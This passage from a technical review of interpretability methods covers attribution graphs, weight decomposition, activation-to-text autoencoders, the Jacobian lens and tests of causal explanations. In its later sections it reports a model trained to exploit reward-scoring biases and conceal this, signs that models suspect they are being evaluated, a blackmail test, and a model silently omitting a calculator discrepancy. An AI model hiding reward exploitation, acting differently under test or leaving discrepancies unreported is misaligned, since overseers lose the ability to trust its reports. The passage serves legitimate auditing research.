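In the toy network's run on (3, 1), the output receives 8 from h1 and -2 from h2. If a transcoder reproduced h2 as 1.5 instead of 2, the output would be 6.5, and an error node would have to contribute the missing -0.5. The graph doesn't explain where an error node's value comes from.

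An *attribution graph* shows these contributions for one output. It can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so a pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. The default settings typically remove about nine in ten nodes and lower the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Researchers then group related features by hand. For example, three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts can count as one if only the first letter of the word matters.

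The graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues test these by changing features in the original model, usually by reversing the sign of the activations of a group of features, and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. In 2025 Anthropic released software for making these graphs for models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*).

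### Two-digit sums and rhymes

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One of the simplest examples is 36 + 59. The graph shows two main routes that together produce the answer, 95. One uses the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5.

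When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude's answer changed from 95 to 98. This fits the graph, since the route for approximate size was mostly intact and only the last digit changed. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, and the graph doesn't explain why the last digit became 1. When asked how it had got 95, Claude described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

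The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. One example is a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the volume's year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the model reuses part of its arithmetic in other contexts, though it doesn't explain what triggers the addition.

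In the second example, Claude completed a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". The graph shows that features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break, before the model writes the second line. These features affect the final word and earlier ones, such as "like" in a comparison that leads up to "rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the features at the line break. Suppressing the features for "rabbit" made the model write a line ending in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. The same change at other positions in the example poem had no effect. The model therefore seems to choose a possible ending in advance, at least in some poems. They found features for planned words in only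 about half of the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether the model didn't plan in the others or the transcoder missed the features.

The researchers who developed the method estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the published explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model does. The estimate is subjective, but it is a good reason not to treat the published examples as typical.

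### What the graphs miss

The most serious gap is attention. Because the method keeps attention weights fixed, a graph can show what a head moved from one position to another but not why the head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Claude correctly answers "B", and the graph traces this to a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)", but the graph doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

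The same problem would arise with the sentence about Mary and John. The S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, so a graph with fixed attention would omit the step that determines which name the model outputs. Wang and colleagues found this step by patching the name movers' queries, but they did not explain it in terms of features.

Error nodes can also hide the important part of a computation. Claude refused a scrambled-letter request to write malware, but the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal because almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes.

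The transcoder may also use different steps from the original model. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer shows a chain of seven steps of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduces the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model strengthens its representation of Copenhagen step by step, the graph misrepresents how it does so.

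Interventions give only partial protection against such errors. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated one feature and measured the effect on another, the graph predicted the relative sizes of the effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But when they made the same change in the replacement model and the original model, the results were similar one layer later and diverged further with each layer after that. In the case studies, they usually changed several features together and chose the layers where the effect was largest. This can confirm that a group of features matters, but it is a weak test of the individual edges.

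### Splitting the weights

Another approach, *parameter decomposition*, splits the network's weights instead of its activations. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), if training puts mechanisms in the weights, researchers should look for them there. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the method, which looks for parts that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input.

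The weights of the toy network's two neurons can be split like this:

```
[ 1   1 ]     [ 1   1 ]     [ 0   0 ]
[ 1  -1 ]  =  [ 0   0 ]  +  [ 1  -1 ]
```

The first part computes x1 + x2 for h1, and the second computes x1 - x2 for h2. For the input (1, 3), the second part gives -2, which ReLU turns into zero. Removing some or all of it leaves the output at 8, so the network doesn't need it for that input. For (3, 1), removing the second part changes the output from 6 to 8. Here each part belongs to one neuron, but a part can also involve many neurons or several attention heads.

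*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied VPD, a new version of the method, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. A second network learns to predict which parts the model needs at each token. Training then removes many different combinations of the parts predicted to be unnecessary, including some that a search selects because they do the most damage.

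Testing different combinations of parts is important because their effects can cancel out. If one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues would therefore count both as necessary.

The decomposition has about 10,000 working parts, of which the model needs an average of 205 at each token position. With only those parts, it predicts text about as well as the original model did after 12% of its training. With all the parts, it does about as well as the original did after 82%. The model's predictions held up reasonably well against a 20-step search for damaging combinations, but a 160-step search ruined them. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches may not be desirable, but this result makes it hard to claim that the parts marked as unnecessary are in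 fact unnecessary.

In its usual form, VPD needed fewer active parts than transcoders to predict text equally well. Part of the advantage came from the training objective, since VPD learns to reproduce the model's output, whereas transcoders usually learn to reproduce each layer's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched the objectives, VPD was no longer consistently better, though its performance depended less on using the same objective for training and testing.

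VPD can also split attention layers into parts, while attribution graphs leave these layers unexplained. The parts it found there typically span several heads, which suggests that a single head isn't always the right unit for circuits such as the indirect-object circuit. As a first practical test, the researchers edited some parts by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

A model with 67 million parameters is very small by current standards. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) reports results for Qwen-3-8B, which is more than 100 times as large. The method jointly splits activations and weights into parts and links each part of the weights to the features it reads or writes. It learns from the weight matrix under study rather than from the model's final output. This makes it easier to use on large models but gives less assurance that the parts matter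 for the output. Cao and colleagues also used it to recover mechanisms behind the indirect-object circuit, which they described by the features that the weights read and write rather than by whole attention heads.

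## Can a language model put another model's activations into words?

Features, circuits and parts of weight matrices need labels before anyone can use them as explanations. Some methods skip this step and turn an activation vector directly into words. The simplest methods use the model's output vocabulary, while others train a second language model to write a description.

### The logit lens

A model's unembedding matrix normally converts the final residual stream into token scores. The *logit lens* applies this matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. The highest-scoring tokens are a rough description of the activation.

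Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and the unembedding matrix uses the direction (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "eight". The logit lens then gives a middle-layer activation of (3, 1) a score of 3 for "spider" and 1 for "eight". This method works only if the middle layer uses the same directions as the last one. If an earlier layer encodes the same information as (1, 3), and a later layer swaps the two numbers, the logit lens ranks "eight" first at the earlier layer.

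The logit lens is therefore most reliable near the output. The *tuned lens* is meant to correct for the change in directions between layers by training a linear map for each layer to match the model's final output. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026), it tends to show the answer too early, so it can miss the intermediate steps that researchers want to see. Both lenses produce lists of single tokens without showing how the tokens relate to each other.

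### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take an activation and answer questions about it in ordinary sentences. Researchers insert the activation into the oracle's input in place of one token's embedding and add a question such as "What language is this text in?" To train the oracle, they need activations they already know something about. One dataset contains conversations in which an earlier instruction determines what the assistant will do, along with questions that the instruction answers.

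Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles and found them fragile. Rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers used a single narrow dataset, so better training might help. But the question also gives the oracle a hint. If someone asks whether a model represents its user as Russian, the oracle can guess a plausible answer without using the activation.

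### How a natural language autoencoder works

The main proposal of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, needs neither questions nor known answers. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) compresses an activation and reconstructs it, as a sparse autoencoder does, but the compressed form is a text of up to about 500 tokens. The NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation h and writes a description z. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and outputs a vector h':

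```
z    = verbalizer(h)
h'   = reconstructor(z)

loss = average of |h - h'|^2
FVE  = 1 - loss / (average of |h - average h|^2)
```

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation, and 1 if every reconstruction is perfect.

A verbalizer that has never received a middle-layer activation as input writes nonsense, so unmodified copies of the model don't work, and training begins with a "warm start" on summaries. The researchers cut off ordinary texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write this summary when given the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation when given the summary. This brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

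The second stage is reinforcement learning. A gradient can't pass from the reconstruction error back through a choice of words, so the verbalizer receives a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. A penalty discourages it from drifting from readable text. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

This takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, a model with public weights, the second stage ran on 16 H100 processors for a day and a half. Describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about five million more tokens.

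### Turning the rabbit into a mouse

To test whether the descriptions are related to the model's output, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot, in which Claude plans its rhyme in advance. The verbalizer's description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor to get two vectors. They then added the difference between these vectors to the model's residual stream at the line break.

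With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model. It is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate. That description also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Both versions of the description contained the phrase, so its effect would largely cancel out when one vector was subtracted from the other.

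The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

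### Finding the cause of a fault

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was changed to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a different reply language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned others.

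This led the researchers to suspect that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is the best evidence that the method is useful, because the examples exist whether or not the descriptions were accurate. Proving that these examples caused the fault would require training the model without them.

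A more systematic test used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier auditing exercise. Its developers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an agent without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

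This is a clear improvement, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of attempts. Three details also limit what the result says about auditing an unfamiliar model:

- The researchers chose the NLA's layer using earlier work on the same model. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the idea of exploiting the scoring system.
- An agent that could search the pretraining text did well without an NLA, and adding one gave no benefit.
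- The researchers had revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. They checked the rules against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand.

### Invented details

The "white jacket" is an example of *confabulation*, in which a description includes false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that false claims about the input occur "at a substantial rate", and that this rate stays roughly flat during training. Most of the false claims are at least loosely related to the text. If the text refers to a historical dynasty, for example, the description may name a king who isn't in the text.

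They therefore advise reading descriptions for themes rather than details. In their tests, claims about a text's general subject were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more often true than isolated ones. A recurring claim can still be false, though, because neighbouring activations may be similar enough to cause the same mistake.

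A false description can still produce a good reconstruction. Suppose an activation is (10, 0), where the 10 represents a Korean dynasty and the second number would be 1 if the text mentioned a certain king. The text doesn't mention him, but the description does, so the reconstructor outputs (10, 1). The squared error is 1, only 1% of the activation's squared length, because the description still conveys the dynasty.

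Deleting claims from real descriptions gave results consistent with this. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction most, followed by removing false claims related to the text, then unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to show reliably whether any particular claim was true. Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that descriptions become much more useful. On one classification test for the Opus 4.6 NLA, accuracy rose only from 83% to 86% during reinforcement learning.

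The two networks could, in principle, develop a private code. If the verbalizer always wrote "rabbit" for a mouse and the reconstructor learned to reverse the swap, the loss would not change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the information is probably not hidden in the exact wording or order. A paraphrase would still preserve a consistent swap of "rabbit" and "mouse". Comparing descriptions with the original text can expose such a swap, but only in claims about the text.

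### Claims that nobody can check against the text

The most interesting claims are about what the model represents but does not write, such as a suspicion that a conversation is a test. Anthropic reports signs of this suspicion in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of conversations in a test of destructive coding, but in less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. A conversation counted if any of 50 descriptions of activations at random positions referred to an evaluation.

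Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this measure by changing how likely the model should be to suspect a test. Steering its activations towards or away from the idea of being tested raised or lowered the measure as expected. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations they tried.

These checks support using the measure to compare tests, as the researchers recommend. They don't establish whether the suspicion comes from the model or the verbalizer. The verbalizer is a copy of Claude and may recognise a benchmark from an activation that represents only the format of a coding problem. More realistic prompts would make benchmarks harder to recognise for the verbalizer as well as the model.

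The measure can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the NLA's descriptions mentioned testing less often than Claude's own text did. The descriptions did not mention it even at positions next to Claude's statements about being tested.

### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, avoids invented sentences by returning to single tokens. Like the tuned lens, it corrects for the change of directions between layers, but it measures cause and effect instead of learning to predict the output. A *Jacobian* is a table of gradients. Here it records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when each number in an earlier activation changes slightly:

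```
J       = average of  d(final stream at position t') / d(h at position t)
lens(h) = softmax( W_U * norm( J * h ) )
```

W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The average is over 1,000 prompts and all pairs of positions where t' is at or after t. In the example where a later layer swaps two numbers, J makes the same swap, so the activation (1, 3) becomes (3, 1) and "spider" comes first again.

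Averaging is meant to find what an activation generally makes the model likely to write, now or later, rather than its effect in one prompt. It can also make the lens miss effects that depend on context. If a direction raises a token's score by 2 in half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average is zero.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the J-lens shows "spider", a word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations, the answer changed to "6". On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time.

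### What the J-space carries

The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. The *J-space* consists of all sums of a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. It resembles a sparse autoencoder's dictionary with the labels fixed in advance. An activation's J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the activation's variance.

That small part has a large effect on some tasks. For another 90 questions, the researchers found the direction for each intermediate step without using the J-lens, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping only the rest. The 28% fell to 6% when they prevented the swap from affecting the J-space in later layers.

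To see what the model could do without the J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a range of layers, sparing those for tokens the model was about to output. Accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell to nearly zero under the heaviest ablation. Performance on summarising, translating and writing sonnets fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The model's ability to judge sentiment and grammar, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage was almost unaffected.

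The experiment removed ten directions at a time, though about 25 are typically active, and this badly impaired the model on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore goes too far in describing the experiment as deleting the J-space "entirely" and in listing recall of simple facts among the things that do not involve the J-space. According to the full paper, nobody can yet predict which tasks will need it.

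### The commentators' reservations

Anthropic compares the J-space to a *global workspace*, which one theory of consciousness describes as a shared store that many separate brain processes can read. The company takes no position on whether the model has experiences, and it invited outside researchers to comment.

Dehaene and Naccache, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, are enthusiastic about the parallel, which draws on their own theory. But they point out that the J-space consists of directions through ordinary neurons, whereas their theory predicts specialised neurons in the brain. They also consider 25 active concepts a surprisingly large number for a workspace, but suspect that many are different words for the same idea. Later tests by Anthropic supported this suspicion. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only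 one or two were present in any one layer.

In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept that some of the model's representations are unusually available for reasoning and report. They are less convinced that these form a single system. One set might help with arithmetic and another with creative writing, through separate mechanisms that hardly affect each other. The J-lens selects directions for their effect on the output, so their influence on many parts of the network is partly to be expected. Butlin and colleagues still consider the results significant, because this selection alone would not predict all the effects Anthropic found.

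They also object to defining the space by the vocabulary. "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may each have their own direction, while "sheepdog" may have none. A count of active J-lens directions could therefore be higher or lower than the number of concepts the model is using.

### An account written by another network

The verbalizer is as hard to understand as the model it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led the verbalizer to make a given claim. Someone could train another NLA to describe the verbalizer's activations, but those descriptions would need checking too.

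AI-written labels for neurons raise a similar concern, but a neuron label predicts how the neuron will respond to new text, so researchers can test it on examples the labeller hasn't seen. An NLA instead writes a new description for every activation. Its vocabulary and style also come partly from the warm start, when Claude Opus 4.5, without access to a model's activations, guessed what the model would be using.

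The J-lens is easier to check because anyone with the weights can repeat the calculation, but people still have to interpret the words. When Anthropic told a model not to think about something while copying a sentence, "damn" appeared among the top five J-lens tokens in 82% of trials. The researchers suggest that the model was registering its failure to suppress the thought, but they acknowledge that the instruction itself could have produced the word.

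The J-space results also show why reconstruction is a poor measure of importance. If 10% of an activation's variance carries most of what matters for a reasoning task, an NLA with an FVE of 0.8 could in principle leave out that entire 10%. Even a complete description of an activation would not show how the network computed it or which parts later layers use.

An NLA's description is therefore better treated as a lead than as an explanation. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had computed the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model processed the question. The graph is the better basis for an explanation because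 researchers can intervene on those features and see whether the answer changes.

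## How can an explanation by parts be tested?

Intervening on a component can show that it affects the output, but most explanations include further claims. The explanation of the indirect-object circuit, for example, is that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small identify the indirect object through a certain sequence of steps. Researchers use different tests for whether an explanation includes the right parts and for whether those parts carry out the steps it describes.

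### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Wang and colleagues, who found that circuit, proposed three criteria. Let F be performance on the task, M the whole model, C the circuit, K a set of the circuit's components and v one component:

```
Faithfulness:  |F(M) - F(C)| is small
Completeness:  |F(C without K) - F(M without K)| is small for every K
Minimality:    |F(C without K and v) - F(C without K)| is large
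               for every v, with some choice of K
```

Faithfulness has a narrower meaning here than in Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, because it compares only the outputs.

Suppose a model receives an input X that is 0 or 1. Components A, B and D each copy X. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, and nothing reads D. If F is the output for X = 1, and ablation sets a component to zero, three possible circuits compare as follows:

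| Circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No: without A, the circuit outputs 0 and the model outputs 1 | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes: once B is gone, removing A changes the output |
| A, B and D | Yes | Yes | No: removing D never changes the output |

The minimality test needs the set K because removing A alone from the second circuit changes nothing while B is still there.

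*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) relates faithfulness and completeness to sufficiency and necessity. A faithful circuit is roughly sufficient for the behaviour, and a complete one is also necessary, so ablating it removes the behaviour. Component A is sufficient but not necessary.

Every head in the indirect-object circuit passed the minimality test, but some barely passed, with an effect of about 1% of the original logit difference. Completeness is harder to establish, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues could only sample these subsets and search for ones on which the circuit did badly, and they found some.

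A circuit's score also depends on what replaces the ablated components, as Miller and colleagues showed. For example, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) keeps 67 heads and replaces the output of every other head at the position where the model answers. When the replacements were averages from natural text, the model's margin for the answer fell from 1.13 to -0.79, so none of the ability was left. The output can also be divided exactly among the model's components, but the paper treats this as accounting rather than a test of faithfulness, because the contributions add up whether or not anyone has understood what the components do.

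### Predictions about new inputs

A good explanation should also hold for inputs that weren't used to find it. Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating both names would cause GPT-2 small to make more errors, and it did. A more routine test measures a circuit's faithfulness on variants of its task.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits for the indirect-object task on different kinds of sentences. Each circuit contained 5% of GPT-2's connections. A circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on such sentences and -0.62 on sentences with three. Another, found on a variant labelled "letter", scored about the same on that variant (0.40) as on the two-person sentences (0.42). The first circuit scored poorly even on two-person sentences, so it may have been too small to capture the task at all.

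Two explanations of a network can predict the same outputs but describe different intermediate steps, so checking their predictions against the network's outputs cannot show which is correct. For example, one way to add x, y and z is to compute x + y and then add z, and another is to compute y + z and then add x. Both methods always give the same answer, so telling them apart requires looking at the intermediate sum.

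### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a network, because they have its weights, but they lack a description that people can understand. An algorithm with a few readable steps would provide one, and the theory of causal abstraction defines when such an algorithm is a true simplification of the network.

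The definition relies on an *alignment*, which assigns a group of neurons to each variable in the algorithm and maps the group's activations to the variable's value. An alignment can leave out some neurons and map different activations to the same value. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as making the corresponding change to its neurons.

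Researchers usually test an explanation by parts with *interchange interventions*. They run the network on a base input but replace the activations of one group of neurons with those from a source input. They then make the corresponding swap in the algorithm the explanation proposes and compare the two outputs. The share of swaps for which the outputs agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

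Take a network that adds three positive numbers:

```
h1  = ReLU(x + y)
h2  = ReLU(z)
out = h1 + h2
```

The base input (1, 2, 3) gives 6, and the source input (4, 5, 7) gives 16. Swapping in values from the source gives these results:

| Where | Value taken from the source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Network | h1 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Network | h2 | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| Network | h1 and h2 | 9 + 7 = 16 |
| Algorithm (x + y) + z | x + y | 9 + 3 = 12 |
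| Algorithm x + (y + z) | y + z | 1 + 12 = 13 |

The first algorithm agrees with the network if h1 stands for x + y. The second predicts 13, which no swap of neurons produces, so this pair of inputs is enough to reject it.

Accepting the first algorithm requires many more swaps. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an accuracy of 100% means the algorithm abstracts the network exactly, and a lower accuracy means it does so approximately. In practice, researchers test only a sample of swaps, so an algorithm with 100% accuracy could still fail on swaps they didn't test.

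The test can also pass algorithms that the network doesn't follow. Suppose another network copies x, y and z into three separate neurons and adds them all at the end. If the first two neurons together stand for x + y, swapping them gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the first algorithm predicts. If the last two stand for y + z, swapping them gives 1 + 5 + 7 = 13, as the second predicts. Both algorithms score 100%, although the network adds the three numbers in one step.

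### Many explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how often this happens in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. In it, they found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways.

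They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could implement them. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once lowered the number, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

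The 85 circuits passed a weak test, because Méloux and colleagues required only that each circuit give correct outputs with the rest of the network deleted. Many of them might fail a test of completeness, as component A does. The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss because they passed interchange interventions. But all these explanations consist of logic gates in tiny networks, and larger models might behave differently. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

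There is also some evidence from language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that a researcher might present as an explanation and tested every subset of each group, in pretrained models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high. Non-uniqueness therefore extends beyond toy networks, but it may be a smaller problem for a model's most confident answers.

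*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers what happens when a company files such an explanation with a regulator. It varies seven defensible choices in the analysis and concludes that evidence from circuits does not hold up when those choices change. It also cites a study in which circuits with different structures carried out the same computation, so two analysts who name different heads may still agree about the algorithm.

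### Maps that fit almost anything

A variable may correspond to a direction instead of a group of neurons. Distributed alignment search handles this by rotating the space of activations and then swapping coordinates in the rotated space. The definition of causal abstraction also allows a nonlinear map in place of the rotation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

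- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The map can work roughly as a lookup table. Since every activation identifies its input, a complicated enough map can decode the input, compute the algorithm's next step and select an activation that leads to the required output. The match then results from the map's own computation.

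The first adding network breaks the second condition. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both give h1 = 3 and h2 = 3, so the hidden layer no longer contains y. No map, however complicated, can recover y + z from it.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models. Their algorithm for the missing-name task chooses the answer based on which of two orders the names come in. With a nonlinear map, its interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

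The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it works on new inputs. The maps for Pythia worked on held-out examples, but in a simpler task one algorithm stayed near 50% even with a nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map was not powerful enough.

Linear maps came close to 100% only on the fully trained Pythia model. This is a good reason to prefer them, but a test that uses them assumes that the network represents the variable linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no proven exception was known among pretrained language models, though it cites small recurrent networks that represent sequences nonlinearly.

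*Parasite Features* (2026) gives an example from grammar of how even a linear map can be misleading. The gender of a subject should not determine whether the verb is singular or plural, but a linear map can make it look as though the model uses gender in this way by combining unrelated directions, including a neuron that plays no causal role.

### Effects through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how patching a direction can produce an effect that the unaltered network never produces. Suppose a layer has two neurons, u and w, and the output equals w. Neuron u is 1 for "Mary" and -1 for "John", but it does not affect the output. Neuron w is 0 for both names. It is *dormant*, meaning that the output would change if it changed, but it does not change.

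Patching along a direction d replaces only the part of the activation that lies along d:

```
h_new = h + ( d · (h_other - h) ) * d
```

| Patched from "Mary" into "John" | u | w | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | -1 | 0 | 0 |
| u | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| w | -1 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole layer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The direction (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The names differ only in u, but the diagonal patch carries half of that difference to w. An experimenter who saw only the last row might conclude that the network uses this direction to tell the names apart. Makelov and colleagues proved that an equal mixture of the two parts gives the strongest illusion, assuming that one part has no effect on the output and the other does not vary between the inputs.

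*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports Makelov and colleagues' figures for the indirect-object task. Patching an illusory direction in an MLP layer lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer raised it by 8%. Comparing the two effects is a useful check, but it does not prove that a direction is illusory, because a direction they validated as genuine also had a larger effect than patching everything at the same place. Checking for unusually large edits does not help either, since a patch along one direction never moves the activation further than the difference between the two runs. In the example, the edit has length 1.41 and the difference has length 2.

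According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that an explanation of this kind can still help predict and control the model. This is a reasonable answer for an engineer who wants to change the output. But it does not support a claim about how the unaltered network identifies the name, because the experimenter created the combination of activations that produces the effect.

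Patching a single component can also activate a dormant pathway. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in this field, patching assumes that there are no such pathways, that the chosen components account for every causal route, and that the score measures the right behaviour. The paper argues that researchers should state these assumptions so that readers can tell what a causal claim depends on.

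### Dead salmon and random baselines

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found small regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, argues that explanations of neural networks have a similar problem. Saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits have all produced plausible results on networks with random weights. The paper therefore proposes applying the same method to many randomised copies of the network and calculating

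```
p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well)
    / (1 + number of random copies)
```

If none of 20 random copies matches the trained network's score, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If one does, p is 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Some familiar results looked much weaker when compared with results from 100 random copies of BERT. In every layer of the trained model, probes for whether a film review was positive did far better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already in the word embeddings and survives random processing.

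The right baseline depends on the claim. To test whether Pythia-160M learns where places are, researchers randomised its layers but kept its trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, but only about 38% after passing through the random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, which is evidence that the trained layers add spatial information.

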